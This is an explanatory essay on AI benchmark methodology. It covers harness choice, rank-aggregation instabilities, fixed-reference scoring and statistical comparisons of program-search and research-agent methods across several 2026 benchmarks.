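Some benchmarks run two competitions on the same tasks, with different rules about what entrants may change. MLPerf's training benchmark measures how long a computer system takes to train a neural network to a set quality. In the closed division, entrants must use the reference model and an equivalent training procedure, so that differences in time reflect the hardware and the software that runs it. In the open division, they may change the model and the procedure but must reach the same quality on the same data. An open-division result can show that a much faster approach exists,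 but not how much of the speed comes from the computer system.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, fixes the hardware and the networks and separates entries by how they are tuned. Under its external tuning rules, entrants specify a range of settings for their algorithm in advance, and the benchmark tries a limited number of them and uses the best. Under its self-tuning rules, the algorithm must choose any settings itself during the timed run. The same distinction would suit agents. A harness that engineers spent weeks adjusting to a benchmark may score the same as one that an agent adjusted within its budget, but only the second score takes the work of adjustment into account.

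### Benchmarks in which the harness is the candidate

A benchmark can also test how well competitors improve a harness. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, competitors edit the code around a fixed target model. Each competitor is itself a language model in a coding harness, so the benchmark's designers must also decide whether that second harness belongs to the protocol or to the method. *HarnessOpt-Bench* handles this by running five competing models both in a shared harness called opencode and in the harness that each model's developer provides.

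The score is the share of the possible improvement that a competitor achieves on hidden test cases. If the starting agent gets 0.4 and the final one gets 0.7, the gain is 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, so the score is 0.5. The next table averages the published gains over the three tasks that start from a working agent.

| Competing model | Shared harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
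| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The models differ by up to 0.40 in the shared harness, while changing the harness shifts no model's average by more than about 0.10. Three of the five models scored higher in the shared harness than in their developer's own. The ranking stays mostly the same, but Sonnet and Kimi swap places. On OfficeQA, one of the three tasks, Sonnet scores 0.51 to Kimi's 0.41 in the shared harness, but 0.53 to Kimi's 0.59 in the developers' harnesses. Both gaps exceed the benchmark's scoring noise estimate of 0.045 for that task, although each configuration had only two runs.

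On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the harness changed Astra's score by up to 80 points. A likely reason for the difference is that opencode is a complete coding harness, whereas the early ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded information that OpenAI's models are trained to rely on. If so, the choice of common harness matters much less when the harness gives every model the basic features it needs.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes even more. Every entry has the same target model, and the competing models all work in the same harness. Only the competing model changes between entries. It edits the target's harness within limits on rounds, time and steps. It can test its changes on 160 visible tasks, and the final score comes from 448 others. The starting harness, which has little more than a shell command tool, scores 29.7. The best of nine competing models, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score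 to 46.3, and a harness built by people scores 47.5.

Most of that improvement comes from the two source benchmarks that test web search and difficult questions. Sol's harness gained 32.8 points on those two and 3.2 on office tasks. The overall scores match an equal weighting of the five source benchmarks, under which those two contribute 13.1 of the 16.6 points gained.

Huang and colleagues wanted tasks on which a better harness reliably helps, so they ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and measured how strongly the scores on each task correlated with the harnesses' average scores on all the others. They dropped tasks with no positive correlation and preferred those with the highest. This selection makes the benchmark sensitive to what it is meant to measure, but the 16.6-point figure therefore overstates what a better harness would add on an ordinary mix of tasks.

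The 12 harnesses came from experiments with four models. Three of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, also compete in the benchmark and took the top three places. They may be the strongest models, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that respond to the kinds of harness they write. Repeating the selection with harnesses from models outside the competition would help separate the two explanations.

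### Two labelled scores

The strongest reason for a common harness is that it makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent with the standard harness and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent with the adapter in the same ARC-AGI-3 column, a rise of 92 points in less than two months. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scores 62.7 percent, a rise of 55 points. The other 37 points come from moving GPT-6 to the adapter, along with a small change in reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming a harness in that sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the 62.7 percent score alongside it.

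A common harness also helps keep old and new scores comparable. ARC Prize can run a later model in the same published code, whereas a provider's adapter relies on services that the provider may change. The adapter also carries forward private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so nobody outside the company can examine what the model retained.

However, a common harness can badly understate what a model can do. OpenAI's customers use its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a forecast of what those customers can automate should start from the adapter score. ARC Prize originally objected to strategies that people write for particular games, and the adapter contains none. A minimal harness isn't neutral either, since it favours models that write good notes. ARC Prize tries to give people and AI systems the same test, but people keep their private thoughts from one move to the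 next, and Astra could do this only with the adapter.

Comparing models with people also limits how much a harness should add. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. Astra used it to build maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

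ARC Prize now reports standard and adapter results under separate labels, which is the best available approach when the two serve different purposes. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is closer to what users get. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes a third category for harnesses that competitors build themselves, where most scores are self-reported. Each score still has to keep its label, which is easy to lose when the best results are put in a single column.

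Even the standard harness will eventually need new features, and adding them changes the protocol for every model. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect. It keeps each task and its correct result fixed while the harness gains tools, skills or specialist agents over three to six stages. At each stage the agent gets everything added so far, including items that are useless for the task and may distract it. A benchmark that upgraded its common harness could run a smaller version of this test by running a few older models in both versions of the harness and publishing the scores side by side.

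## Combining task scores so that new entrants do not change old results

A benchmark's published results can shift even if its task interface, verifier, budget and harness stay the same. The rest of the protocol is the rule that combines a method's scores on many tasks into one figure. Some rules also use the other entrants' scores, so a new entrant can change old results.

Averaging raw scores works badly when tasks have different units. In one *Frontier-Eng* comparison, the two best entries on a battery-charging task scored 120.80 and 113.53, and the two best on an inventory task scored 0.9929 and 0.9694. In a plain average, the first gap would count about 300 times as much as the second, although nobody chose that weighting. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) calls such averages misleading and describes average rank as a common alternative.

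### Average rank

*Frontier-Eng* uses average rank as its main summary. On each task, the method with the best valid score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied methods share the average of their places. The average rank of method m over N tasks is:

R(m) = (1/N) · Σᵢ rankᵢ(m)

When a benchmark compares methods by their average rank across tasks, where lower is better, new entrants can reverse the order of two existing methods. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 4/3 to B's 5/3. Then C and D enter. They trail both A and B on the first two tasks and finish between B and A on the third. A's average rises to 2 while B's stays at 5/3, so B now leads, although neither method's task scores have changed.

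| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with two entrants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, with two entrants | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, with four entrants | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, with four entrants | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A was ahead of B and is now behind it, although neither method has changed and nobody has rerun anything. Writing the same average another way shows why:

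R(m) = 1 + Σₖ L(m, k)

L(m, k) is the share of tasks on which rival k beats m, with a tie counting as half. Every new entrant adds a term to each method's average. C and D each beat A on one task in three and never beat B, so each adds a term of 0.33 to A's average and a term of 0 to B's.

The same thing happens in Frontier-Eng's data. In the first comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V3.2 had an average rank of 4.41 and gpt-oss-120b had 4.46. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is removed and the averages are recalculated from the published ranks, DeepSeek has 4.03 and gpt-oss has 3.97. Their order changes because Gemini beat gpt-oss on 21 of the 47 tasks but beat DeepSeek on only 15. The two models were nearly level to begin with, so treating them as tied loses little.

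New entrants can reverse a large gap too. Jing and Liu (2024), in *Absolute Ranking*, construct a case in which algorithms A and B are compared on 500 problems and lower scores are better. A scores 1 and B scores 99 on 100 of the problems, while A scores 99 and B scores 98 on the other 400. When the comparison includes one weaker algorithm, B has the better average rank, 1.2 to A's 1.8. They then add 97 algorithms that all fall between A and B on the first 100 problems and beat both on the rest. A now has the better average rank, 79.4 to B's 98.2. A standard significance test supports B's lead in the first comparison and A's lead in the second.

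The second order may be right, because A wins by huge margins and B by tiny ones, and the extra entrants let the ranks reflect that. But the order of A and B then depends on how many other algorithms happen to lie between them. Rating systems based on pairwise wins have the same weakness. Jing and Liu fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a strength and uses the strengths of two methods to predict which will win. Its estimate of the chance that A beats B rose from 0.2 to 0.9992 when the other algorithms joined, although A still beat B on only one problem in five.

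Entrants can overtake a rival in average rank by also submitting weakened copies of their own program. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) compared published results of programs that classify time series on 108 datasets. Replacing a weakened copy of one program, TS-CHIEF, with a weakened copy of its rival DrCIF moved DrCIF ahead of TS-CHIEF. A weakened copy rarely beats its original, but it beats the rival on some tasks and so worsens the rival's average rank. A developer who enters an agent along with several cheaper versions of it could gain the same advantage unintentionally.

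### Performance profiles

Ranks also discard the size of each win. To recover it, Chi and colleagues add a performance profile, a graph popularized by Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). For each factor α, the graph shows the share of tasks on which a method comes within that factor of the best entrant's result.

Chi and colleagues have used two formulas for that factor. In one version of the paper, it is the best score on the task divided by the method's score. By this formula, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on 20 of 47 tasks and was within a factor of 1.1 of the best on 28. The formula sets the factor to infinity for any score of zero or less, so even the winner gets no credit on a task with only negative scores. This may explain why the table of ranks has Opus first or joint first on 22 tasks rather than 20. Those 22 include a 45-bar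 truss and the 284-part tower. The truss's score is its weight with a minus sign, and if the tower's is too, these two tasks account for the difference.

The other version shifts each task's scores by the worst entrant's score:

ρ(m) = (s_best − s_worst + 1) / (s(m) − s_worst + 1)

The shift makes every term positive, but it also makes every method's result depend on the lowest score. If two methods score 10 and 8, the factor for the second is (10 − 8 + 1)/(8 − 8 + 1) = 3. If a third method enters and scores 0, the factor becomes (10 − 0 + 1)/(8 − 0 + 1) = 11/9, or about 1.22, so the second method looks much closer to the first even though neither of their scores changed.

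The added 1 causes a separate problem because its effect depends on the unit. Suppose the scores of 10 and 8 are speeds in megabits per second. In kilobits they are 10,000 and 8,000, and the factor is 2,001. In gigabits they are 0.010 and 0.008, and the factor is 1.002, so the slower program counts as within 10 percent of the best.

The plain quotient is 1.25 in all three units, and adding a new last-placed entrant doesn't change it, but adding a new winner does. If a third program reaches 16, the factor for the first rises from 1 to 1.6 and the factor for the second from 1.25 to 2. Of Frontier-Eng's summaries, only the win rate doesn't depend on the other entrants. It is the share of tasks on which a method improves on the starting solution, so larger improvements don't raise it.

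### One model run twice

Chi and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 alone, under the same protocol. Its average rank improved from 5.68 to 3.54, which moved it from eighth of nine models to first. Einsia AI lists the new averages for eight of the models, and these add up to 40.19. All nine must add up to 45, so the missing model, gpt-oss-120b, must have an average rank of 4.81.

| Model | First comparison | After the GPT-5.4 rerun |
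|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.18 | 3.63 |
| GLM-5 | 4.02 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.41 | 4.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.46 | 4.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.34 | 5.53 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.60 | 5.82 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 5.63 | 5.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.68 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 6.68 | 6.71 |

The other eight models' average ranks all got worse, although none of them ran again, and their losses add up to the 2.14 that GPT-5.4 gained. The table also understates the change between the top two. In the first comparison, GPT-5.4 beat Opus on eight tasks and tied on four, which is 10 out of 47 if ties count as half. Opus's average rank then rose by 0.45, or 21 places over 47 tasks. Only GPT-5.4 can have caused that, so its tally against Opus must have risen from 10 to 31. It now wins about two thirds of their direct comparisons, though their averages are close, at 3.54 and 3.63.

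A single run per task does not give a reliable ranking, but independent luck on each task can hardly explain a jump this large. Even if GPT-5.4's rank on every task were a random number from 1 to 9, the difference between two 47-task averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.53, and the actual change was four times that. A more likely cause is something that affected many tasks at once, such as a fault in the model provider's service, a different setting, or a model update released under the same name. Several runs on the same afternoon could all share such a fault. Spreading runs over different days and logging failed model calls would make the fault easier to find, and significance tests over repeated runs could then account for ordinary variation.

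Rerunning only one entrant because its score was disappointing biases the comparison in its favor. Suppose two equally good methods each run once, but method 1 gets a second run if it loses and keeps its better score. Method 1 will then finish ahead two times in three. Chi and colleagues may have had a good reason to doubt the first GPT-5.4 result. A fair rule would state in advance what justifies a rerun, apply to every entrant, and require both results to be kept on record.

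Running each task more times and scoring the runs on a fixed scale would address both problems, but would require more running time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a benchmark of 34 long programming tasks, runs every model five times per task and scores each run from 0 to 100 percent, so adding a model does not change earlier scores. Each run can last up to 20 hours, which means testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of running time.

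### Measuring against a fixed reference

For many engineering tasks, nobody knows what score should count as 100 percent. Chen and colleagues handle this in AgenticBBO-Bench by fixing two points on each task's scale. The lower point, b, is the best of the initial observations that every method receives. The upper point, r, is the final result of a reference optimiser with the same budget. The reference uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested candidates from those already tested. If the reference improves on b, the quality of a score y is:

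q(y) = 0.6 · (y − b)/(r − b), for y between b and r

q(y) = 1 − 0.4 · e^(−1.5·(y − r)/(r − b)), for y above r

With b = 10 and r = 16, the scale looks like this:

| Score | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Changing the unit multiplies every difference by the same number, which cancels. The formula doesn't use competing agents' results, so a new entrant cannot change an old score. The benchmark then uses these qualities to compute its anytime score.

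When Chen and colleagues know the best possible value, they replace the exponential curve with a straight line from 0.6 at the reference to 1 at the optimum. *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020) tests decisions about where to steer a drill underground. It needs only one anchor because it scores each round as a percentage of a near-optimal result that a computer finds with full knowledge of the simulated rock. An automated system came second among the 30 qualified participants. A new competitor could change that ranking without changing anyone's percentage.

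A fixed reference requires extra runs, and it also determines how much a gain on one task counts relative to a gain on another. Suppose quality is proportional to the gain over the starting score, with the reference scoring 0.6 on each task. Method A gains 6 on one task and 1 on a second, while method B gains 3 and 2. If the reference gains 10 on both tasks, A's average quality is 0.21 and B's is 0.15. If the reference gains only 2 on the second task, A's average is 0.33 and B's is 0.39. Fixing the reference keeps the order of A and B stable, but a different reference could have reversed it.

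A weak reference also makes small gains look large. If the reference improves a score only from 10 to 10.1, a method that reaches 10.2 gets 0.91. When the reference doesn't improve the score at all, Chen and colleagues instead use the spread of the initial observations to set the scale. The curve flattens at high scores, so the scale will show little difference between future methods that far exceed the reference. In the table, going from 22 to 28 adds only 0.07. The benchmark must also store the reference's actual results, because rerunning the optimiser with newer software could change every score.

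### Frozen pools and published raw scores

A benchmark can use ranks without changing old results if it ranks each new entrant only against a fixed pool of earlier entries. This requires no known optimum and no choice of scale. The benchmark has to freeze the entries' scores as well as their names, since replacing GPT-5.4's first result with its second would change the average rank of every method ranked against it. The choice of pool still affects the order, and the pool can't separate two new methods that both beat all nine old models on every task, because both have an average rank of 1.

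Jing and Liu propose a more ambitious version, absolute ranking, which ranks a method against all possible algorithms, so adding any finite number of real ones does not change its rank. They estimate this rank by sampling hypothetical algorithms, which requires assumptions about which ones to sample.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues prefer to report each pair of methods separately, using only those two methods' scores, so new entrants cannot change old results. Each comparison can include the average size of the difference as well as the number of wins. Pairwise results are harder to read, since nine models make 36 pairs. They also may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B on most tasks while B beats C and C beats A.

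Publishing the raw score of every run, along with the starting scores, takes almost no effort whichever summary a benchmark chooses. With only a table of ranks, researchers can remove an entrant, as in the recalculation without Gemini, but they cannot add one, because they cannot tell where its score would fall among the ranks 1 to 9. With raw scores, later researchers can compute any of these summaries for any set of entrants, but they can also pick whichever one favours their method. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) points out that averaging scores before ranking and ranking before averaging can produce different winners from the same data. The benchmark should therefore name its main summary before results come in.

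Ranks still have advantages. They let a designer combine megabits, kilograms and diffraction efficiency without knowing the best possible value of any of them, and no single task can dominate the total. They also stay the same if a designer rescales a task's score, takes its logarithm, or makes any other change that preserves the order. These are good reasons to use ranks for a single comparison among a fixed set of entrants. On a leaderboard that stays open, an average rank needs a date and a list of the entrants beside it, and a score on a fixed scale is better for comparing results across years.

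## What comparisons of search methods under one protocol have found

Raw scores from repeated runs also let readers judge whether one method's lead over another is more than luck. Few published comparisons have enough runs for this. Gupta and colleagues put the usual number at three per method. Their July 2026 study, the most extensive controlled comparison of search methods they know of, covers 30 methods and 12 model-problem pairs and used more than 3.1 million rollouts.

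### From a greedy baseline to OpenEvolve

Gupta and colleagues call their search methods harnesses, and build them all from a baseline called sequential best-of-N. At each step, the baseline takes the best program found so far, has the model write N modified versions, scores them, and starts again from the new best. It never goes back to a weaker program. Five changes turn it into OpenEvolve:

1. Pick the program to modify from the K best so far, instead of always taking the best.
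2. With a small probability ε, pick any earlier program, good or bad.
3. Write fewer versions per step and take more steps.
4. Show the model other earlier programs as inspiration, chosen to differ from one another.
5. Run several populations in parallel and let them exchange their best programs.

A second series of changes leads to the tree search in TTT-Discover, the system of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but without its updates to the model's weights. In its simplest form, the tree search modifies the program x with the highest value of:

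Q(x) + c · √(log(Nₚ + 1) / (1 + Nₓ))

Q(x) is the best score among x and all its descendants. Nₓ is the number of times the search has modified x, Nₚ is the same count for its parent, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks each time the search modifies x, so the search also selects programs it has modified less often. Later versions weight the term by each program's rank and modify several programs at once.

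The problems are circle packing, Heilbronn's problem inside an equilateral triangle, and an autocorrelation problem. The goal of the last one is to find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself is as flat as possible, measured by a ratio that would be 1 for a perfectly flat result. All methods get the same number of rollouts within a combination, but combinations with the larger models get fewer, to limit the cost. The table shows the baseline's average score in each combination.

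| Model | Rollouts per run | Baseline runs | Circle packing | Heilbronn | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,600 | 100 | 0.709 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 100 | 0.850 | 0.321 | 0.946 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 320 | 30 | 0.968 | 0.830 | 0.942 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 30 | 0.963 | 0.774 | 0.927 |

Changing the model raises the average score on Heilbronn's problem almost eightfold. Runs of the same method with the same model can also score very differently. On that problem, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.32, but its best run reached 0.88. With GPT-OSS-20B on the autocorrelation problem, the 30 baseline runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, largely because of the learning rate in the programs the model wrote. All nine final programs with a rate of at least 0.1 were in the high-scoring group, while 11 of the 16 with a rate of 0.02 or less were in the low-scoring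 one. Three runs of this method could easily have all fallen in the same group.

### Testing the best of five runs

Each of the other methods ran five times per combination, and Gupta and colleagues kept the best of the five scores. To see how unusual that score was, they drew five runs at random from the stored baseline runs, noted the best score, and repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the baseline's best score was at least as good as the other method's.

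With Qwen2.5-3B on circle packing, for example, a method that picked a random earlier program 30 percent of the time had a best score of 0.873. Only one of the 100 baseline runs did better. Five random draws from the baseline runs would include that run with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, which gives a p-value of 4.9 percent, just below the usual threshold of 5 percent. If two baseline runs had done better, the p-value would have been about 9.6 percent.

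With only 30 baseline runs, a method has to beat all of them to pass, because even one better baseline run gives a p-value of about 16 percent. A method that does beat all 30 gets a p-value below 0.00001, which greatly overstates the evidence. If the new method were identical to the baseline, each of the 35 runs (30 baseline and five new) would be equally likely to be the best, so a new run would be the best 14 percent of the time. The p-value is far lower than this because the resampling treats the stored runs as the baseline's complete distribution. By the same reasoning, an identical method would pass against a pool of 100 runs about 9 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues rightly call these single-combination results exploratory.

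### One method for all twelve combinations

Their main test is stricter. They give each method a majority-win score, the share of random draws in which its best-of-five scores beat the baseline's in at least seven of the 12 combinations. They treat 0.5 as the break-even level in one graph, but a method no better than the baseline would average about 0.39, because a six-six split doesn't count as a win.

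The baseline with one small change, picking a random earlier program 20 percent of the time, had the top score of 0.914. To test the score, Gupta and colleagues mixed this method's five runs with the baseline runs in each combination, picked five at random to treat as the new method's, and recalculated. This avoids the flaw in the first test because any run can end up in either group. Random relabelling produced a score that high only 2.3 percent of the time.

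But this was the best of 30 methods. If none of them differed from the baseline and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about half the time. Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.678. After the correction, none of the 30 methods was significantly better than the baseline.

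The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, with a majority-win score of 0.033 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.978. The test was designed to detect only methods that beat the baseline. A test in the other direction would have given a p-value of about 0.02, which also wouldn't be significant after correction. The evidence that OpenEvolve is worse overall is about as strong as the evidence that a little random exploration is better.

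Individual combinations of problem and model are more informative. On the autocorrelation problem, OpenEvolve with one population averaged about 0.91 with both Qwen models, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for the baseline. That gap is small but reliable, since essentially no random draw of five baseline runs had an average that low. On Heilbronn's problem with Qwen3-4B, OpenEvolve with one population averaged 0.589, far above the baseline's 0.321, but with four populations it averaged only 0.116. Five runs each are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely, but a developer who had tested only this problem and model, with one population, would have had good reason to recommend OpenEvolve.

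### Choosing a method during the run

If the best method varies, a researcher could start several and drop the weak ones. This works only if early scores predict final ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the score after a tenth of a run and the final score was between 0 and 0.47, depending on the combination. Halfway through, it was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a run that has found its best solution by then keeps the same score to the end.

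They gave every strategy a budget equal to five full runs. If it starts m runs, stops them all after a fraction q, and finishes only the best s, the rule is:

m·q + s·(1 − q) ≤ 5

Taking 17 runs to 25 percent and finishing one therefore adds up to 17 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 5 full runs. A more gradual schedule, with 12 runs in the first quarter, five in the second, two in the third and one in the last, also adds up to 5. The scores below are averages over the 12 combinations, multiplied by 100.

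| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen method, run five times | 82.49 |
| Baseline, run five times | 84.35 |
| Five randomly chosen methods, run once each | 84.54 |
| 17 runs to 25%, then one completed | 84.87 |
| 12 runs, then 5, then 2, then 1 | 85.75 |

Committing to a randomly chosen method is worse than using the baseline, and trying five different methods helps only slightly. Dropping weak runs helps more, by up to 1.4 points over the baseline. But about 87 percent of that gain comes from Heilbronn's problem, and 63 percent comes from the smallest model on that problem. Without the results for that model on that problem, the average gain is about 0.6 points.

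These figures come from replaying stored runs, and the gradual schedule was the best of about 20 that Gupta and colleagues tried on the same data, so new runs would probably show a smaller gain. Early stopping can also lower the score. When they limited the choice to versions of the simple tree search, starting 17 runs and finishing one scored 83.80, compared with 84.87 for five complete runs. The loss came from Heilbronn's problem with Qwen3-4B, where the score fell from 57 to 38, presumably because the rule stopped runs that started slowly and would have finished well.

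### Research agents with a shared code editor

The study's three problems are all mathematical, and judging by the budgets, about nine tenths of its rollouts came from the two smallest models. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, and 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or training one with few labelled images. It ran six research agents three times on each task, 324 runs in all. Each agent had 100 steps, where a step is one execution of the task's validation command. At the end, the benchmark tested the version with the best validation score once on held-out data.

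Research agents normally come with their own code editors, so a better result could be due to the editor rather than the search method. Zou and colleagues replaced these editors with a simple one that makes a single model call per change. They also removed features such as literature search, but kept each agent's way of choosing what to try next. This makes the search methods easier to compare, though Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what the complete agents can do.

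A score is the improvement over the starting code as a fraction of the metric's full range, with any decline counted as zero. A rise from 60 to 70 percent accuracy scores 0.1. For three tasks with no natural worst value, the starting result is the lower end of the range. The last column below shows the averages without one task, where the goal is to make it harder for an attacker to tell which images a classifier was trained on.

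| Agent | How it searches | Average | Without the privacy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score rises | 0.192 | 0.169 |
| AIDE | Tree search that also repairs failed programs | 0.178 | 0.157 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Works through a list of independent ideas | 0.132 | 0.140 |
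| AIRA | Tree search with a bonus for neglected branches | 0.132 | 0.139 |

The simplest agent, Autoresearch, scores almost the same as the most complex. The published spread between rounds implies a standard error of roughly 0.017 for the difference between two agents' averages, which is too large to separate the top three. Zou and colleagues say the two leaders score well above the other four, but that depends a lot on the privacy task, which accounts for nearly three quarters of Autoresearch's lead over OpenEvolve.

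On the privacy task, the methods clearly differ. The top three agents averaged between 0.48 and 0.58, and the other three averaged 0.03 or less. The standard deviation between rounds was at most 0.07. Scores on other tasks vary much more between rounds. On one where a classifier must learn new digits without forgetting old ones, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339.

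Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help and stalls when few do. They split the tasks in half by how quickly gains accumulated. Autoresearch, which uses greedy search, was the best agent on the half where gains accumulated faster and close to last on the other. Because the measure comes from the same runs as the scores, the split describes the results more than it tests the explanation.

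AdaptiveSearch, an agent built for the same study, searches greedily at first and branches out once its score has barely moved for 50 steps. It had the highest average score, 0.208, but its lead of 0.015 is smaller than one standard error. Its developers had also seen the other agents' results on these 18 tasks, and one of its settings uses measurements from those 324 runs, so a fair test would need new tasks.

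Across all 324 runs, the number of tokens an agent used was not correlated with its final score. Agents that improved on the starting code sooner tended to finish with higher scores, but only on tasks where gains were frequent. Some of this pattern probably reflects differences in task difficulty, since an easy task gives every agent an early, large gain.

### Agents against direct prompts and numerical optimisers

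AgenticBBO-Bench (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) varies whether a model can run code, as well as the rule for picking the next candidate. It tests DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two ways. In direct prompting, the model reads the task and the earlier results and returns a candidate. As an agent, it can also write and run code in a workspace before it submits anything. Both versions and the numerical optimisers get the same initial results and the same number of new evaluations, and all are compared on the benchmark's anytime scores.

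| Domain | Tasks | New evaluations | Direct prompting | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 24 | 100 | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| Machine-learning settings | 25 | 25 | 0.519 | 0.554 |
| Database settings | 6 | 200 | 0.388 | 0.525 |
| Chip layout | 12 | 200 | 0.465 | 0.544 |
| Molecules | 10 | 200 | 0.565 | 0.840 |

The agent beat direct prompting in all five domains, by 30 percent on average, and beat the best numerical optimiser in four. The exception was database settings, where TuRBO, which fits a statistical model to the region around good candidates, scored 0.660. In chip layout, the agent led the best optimiser by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

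Giving the agent more optimisation tools did not reliably help. On eight tasks, the plain agent averaged 0.589. With an optimiser it could ask for suggestions, it averaged 0.574, and with a full set of optimisation tools, 0.538. The effects on some individual tasks were larger. Suggestions raised the score on one database task from 0.503 to 0.680 and lowered it on another from 0.460 to 0.315. Chen and colleagues think the agent often gains more from writing its own analysis. On a chip-layout task, it fitted a simple model to the layouts it had already tested and used the model to construct a better layout.

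Information about the task had a clearer effect. The agent averaged 0.465 on six real-world tasks when the names of the task and its variables were hidden, and 0.595 when it could see them. Adding expert advice brought the average down slightly, to 0.569. To find out when advice helps, Chen and colleagues built three functions of 12 variables in which only four matter. The agent averaged 0.685 without advice and 0.872 when told which four variables mattered and how the function behaved around them. When the advice named the wrong variables, the average was 0.682.

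On four tasks, an agent that made the early choices and then handed the search to TuRBO scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for an agent that stayed in control and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. The handover also needs fewer model calls than keeping the agent in control.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

The methods compared by Gupta and colleagues and Zou and colleagues differ mainly in how they choose which earlier attempt to build on. Most differences in their results are small compared with the variation between runs, and a greedy search is hard to beat. Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their two simple baselines. In the wing-design study of Yang and colleagues, which tested open-ended agents, explicit reflection or planning also did not consistently lead to better wings.

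The larger and more consistent gains in AgenticBBO-Bench came from letting the model run code and from telling it what the variables meant. Unlike running code, showing variable names is a choice about the task interface, not a difference between methods. Showing the names added 0.13 points, more than the agent's lead over the best numerical optimiser on the mathematical functions.

The studies do not agree on which complex methods are weak. Versions of tree search were among the stronger methods in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but AIRA, which uses a similar rule, tied for last in FML-bench. This may be because Gupta and colleagues value a branch by its best result and AIRA by its average, which matters when only the best result counts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Gupta and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from Temoor Tanveer (2026), whose redesigned search needed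 far fewer attempts than OpenEvolve and made up for a smaller model. The two results are compatible, since OpenEvolve was the weakest method Gupta and colleagues tested.

Researchers have to run several search methods with several models to find out whether the best method depends on the model. *Frontier-Eng* tests three search frameworks with two models. Two models are enough to detect a reversal in the frameworks' ranking, but too few to show how common reversals are. FML-bench used one model for its main comparison, so its ranking of agents might change with another.

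It is also uncertain how far the largest study's conclusions extend. A 3-billion-parameter model that rarely writes a good program may gain little from a better choice of what to modify, while GPT-OSS-20B averages 0.968 on circle packing and has little room to improve. FML-bench makes it more plausible that greedy search is competitive when used with stronger models and on practical tasks, but with three runs per task, it could easily miss moderate differences between methods. Neither study tested a method that updates the model's weights during the search.

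### Testing new methods against stored runs

Gupta and colleagues have released all their runs, with the score at every step. A group with a new method can run it five times in one of the 12 combinations and compare the results with the stored baseline. For a Qwen model, the five runs take 8,000 rollouts, while the 100 baseline runs took 160,000.

A new method can be compared fairly with the stored runs only if it uses the same model, sampling settings, problem statement, starting program and verifier. The study's small open models limit its conclusions, but they make it easier to reuse the same model because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. If a provider changed or withdrew a commercial model, the stored runs would no longer be a fair baseline.

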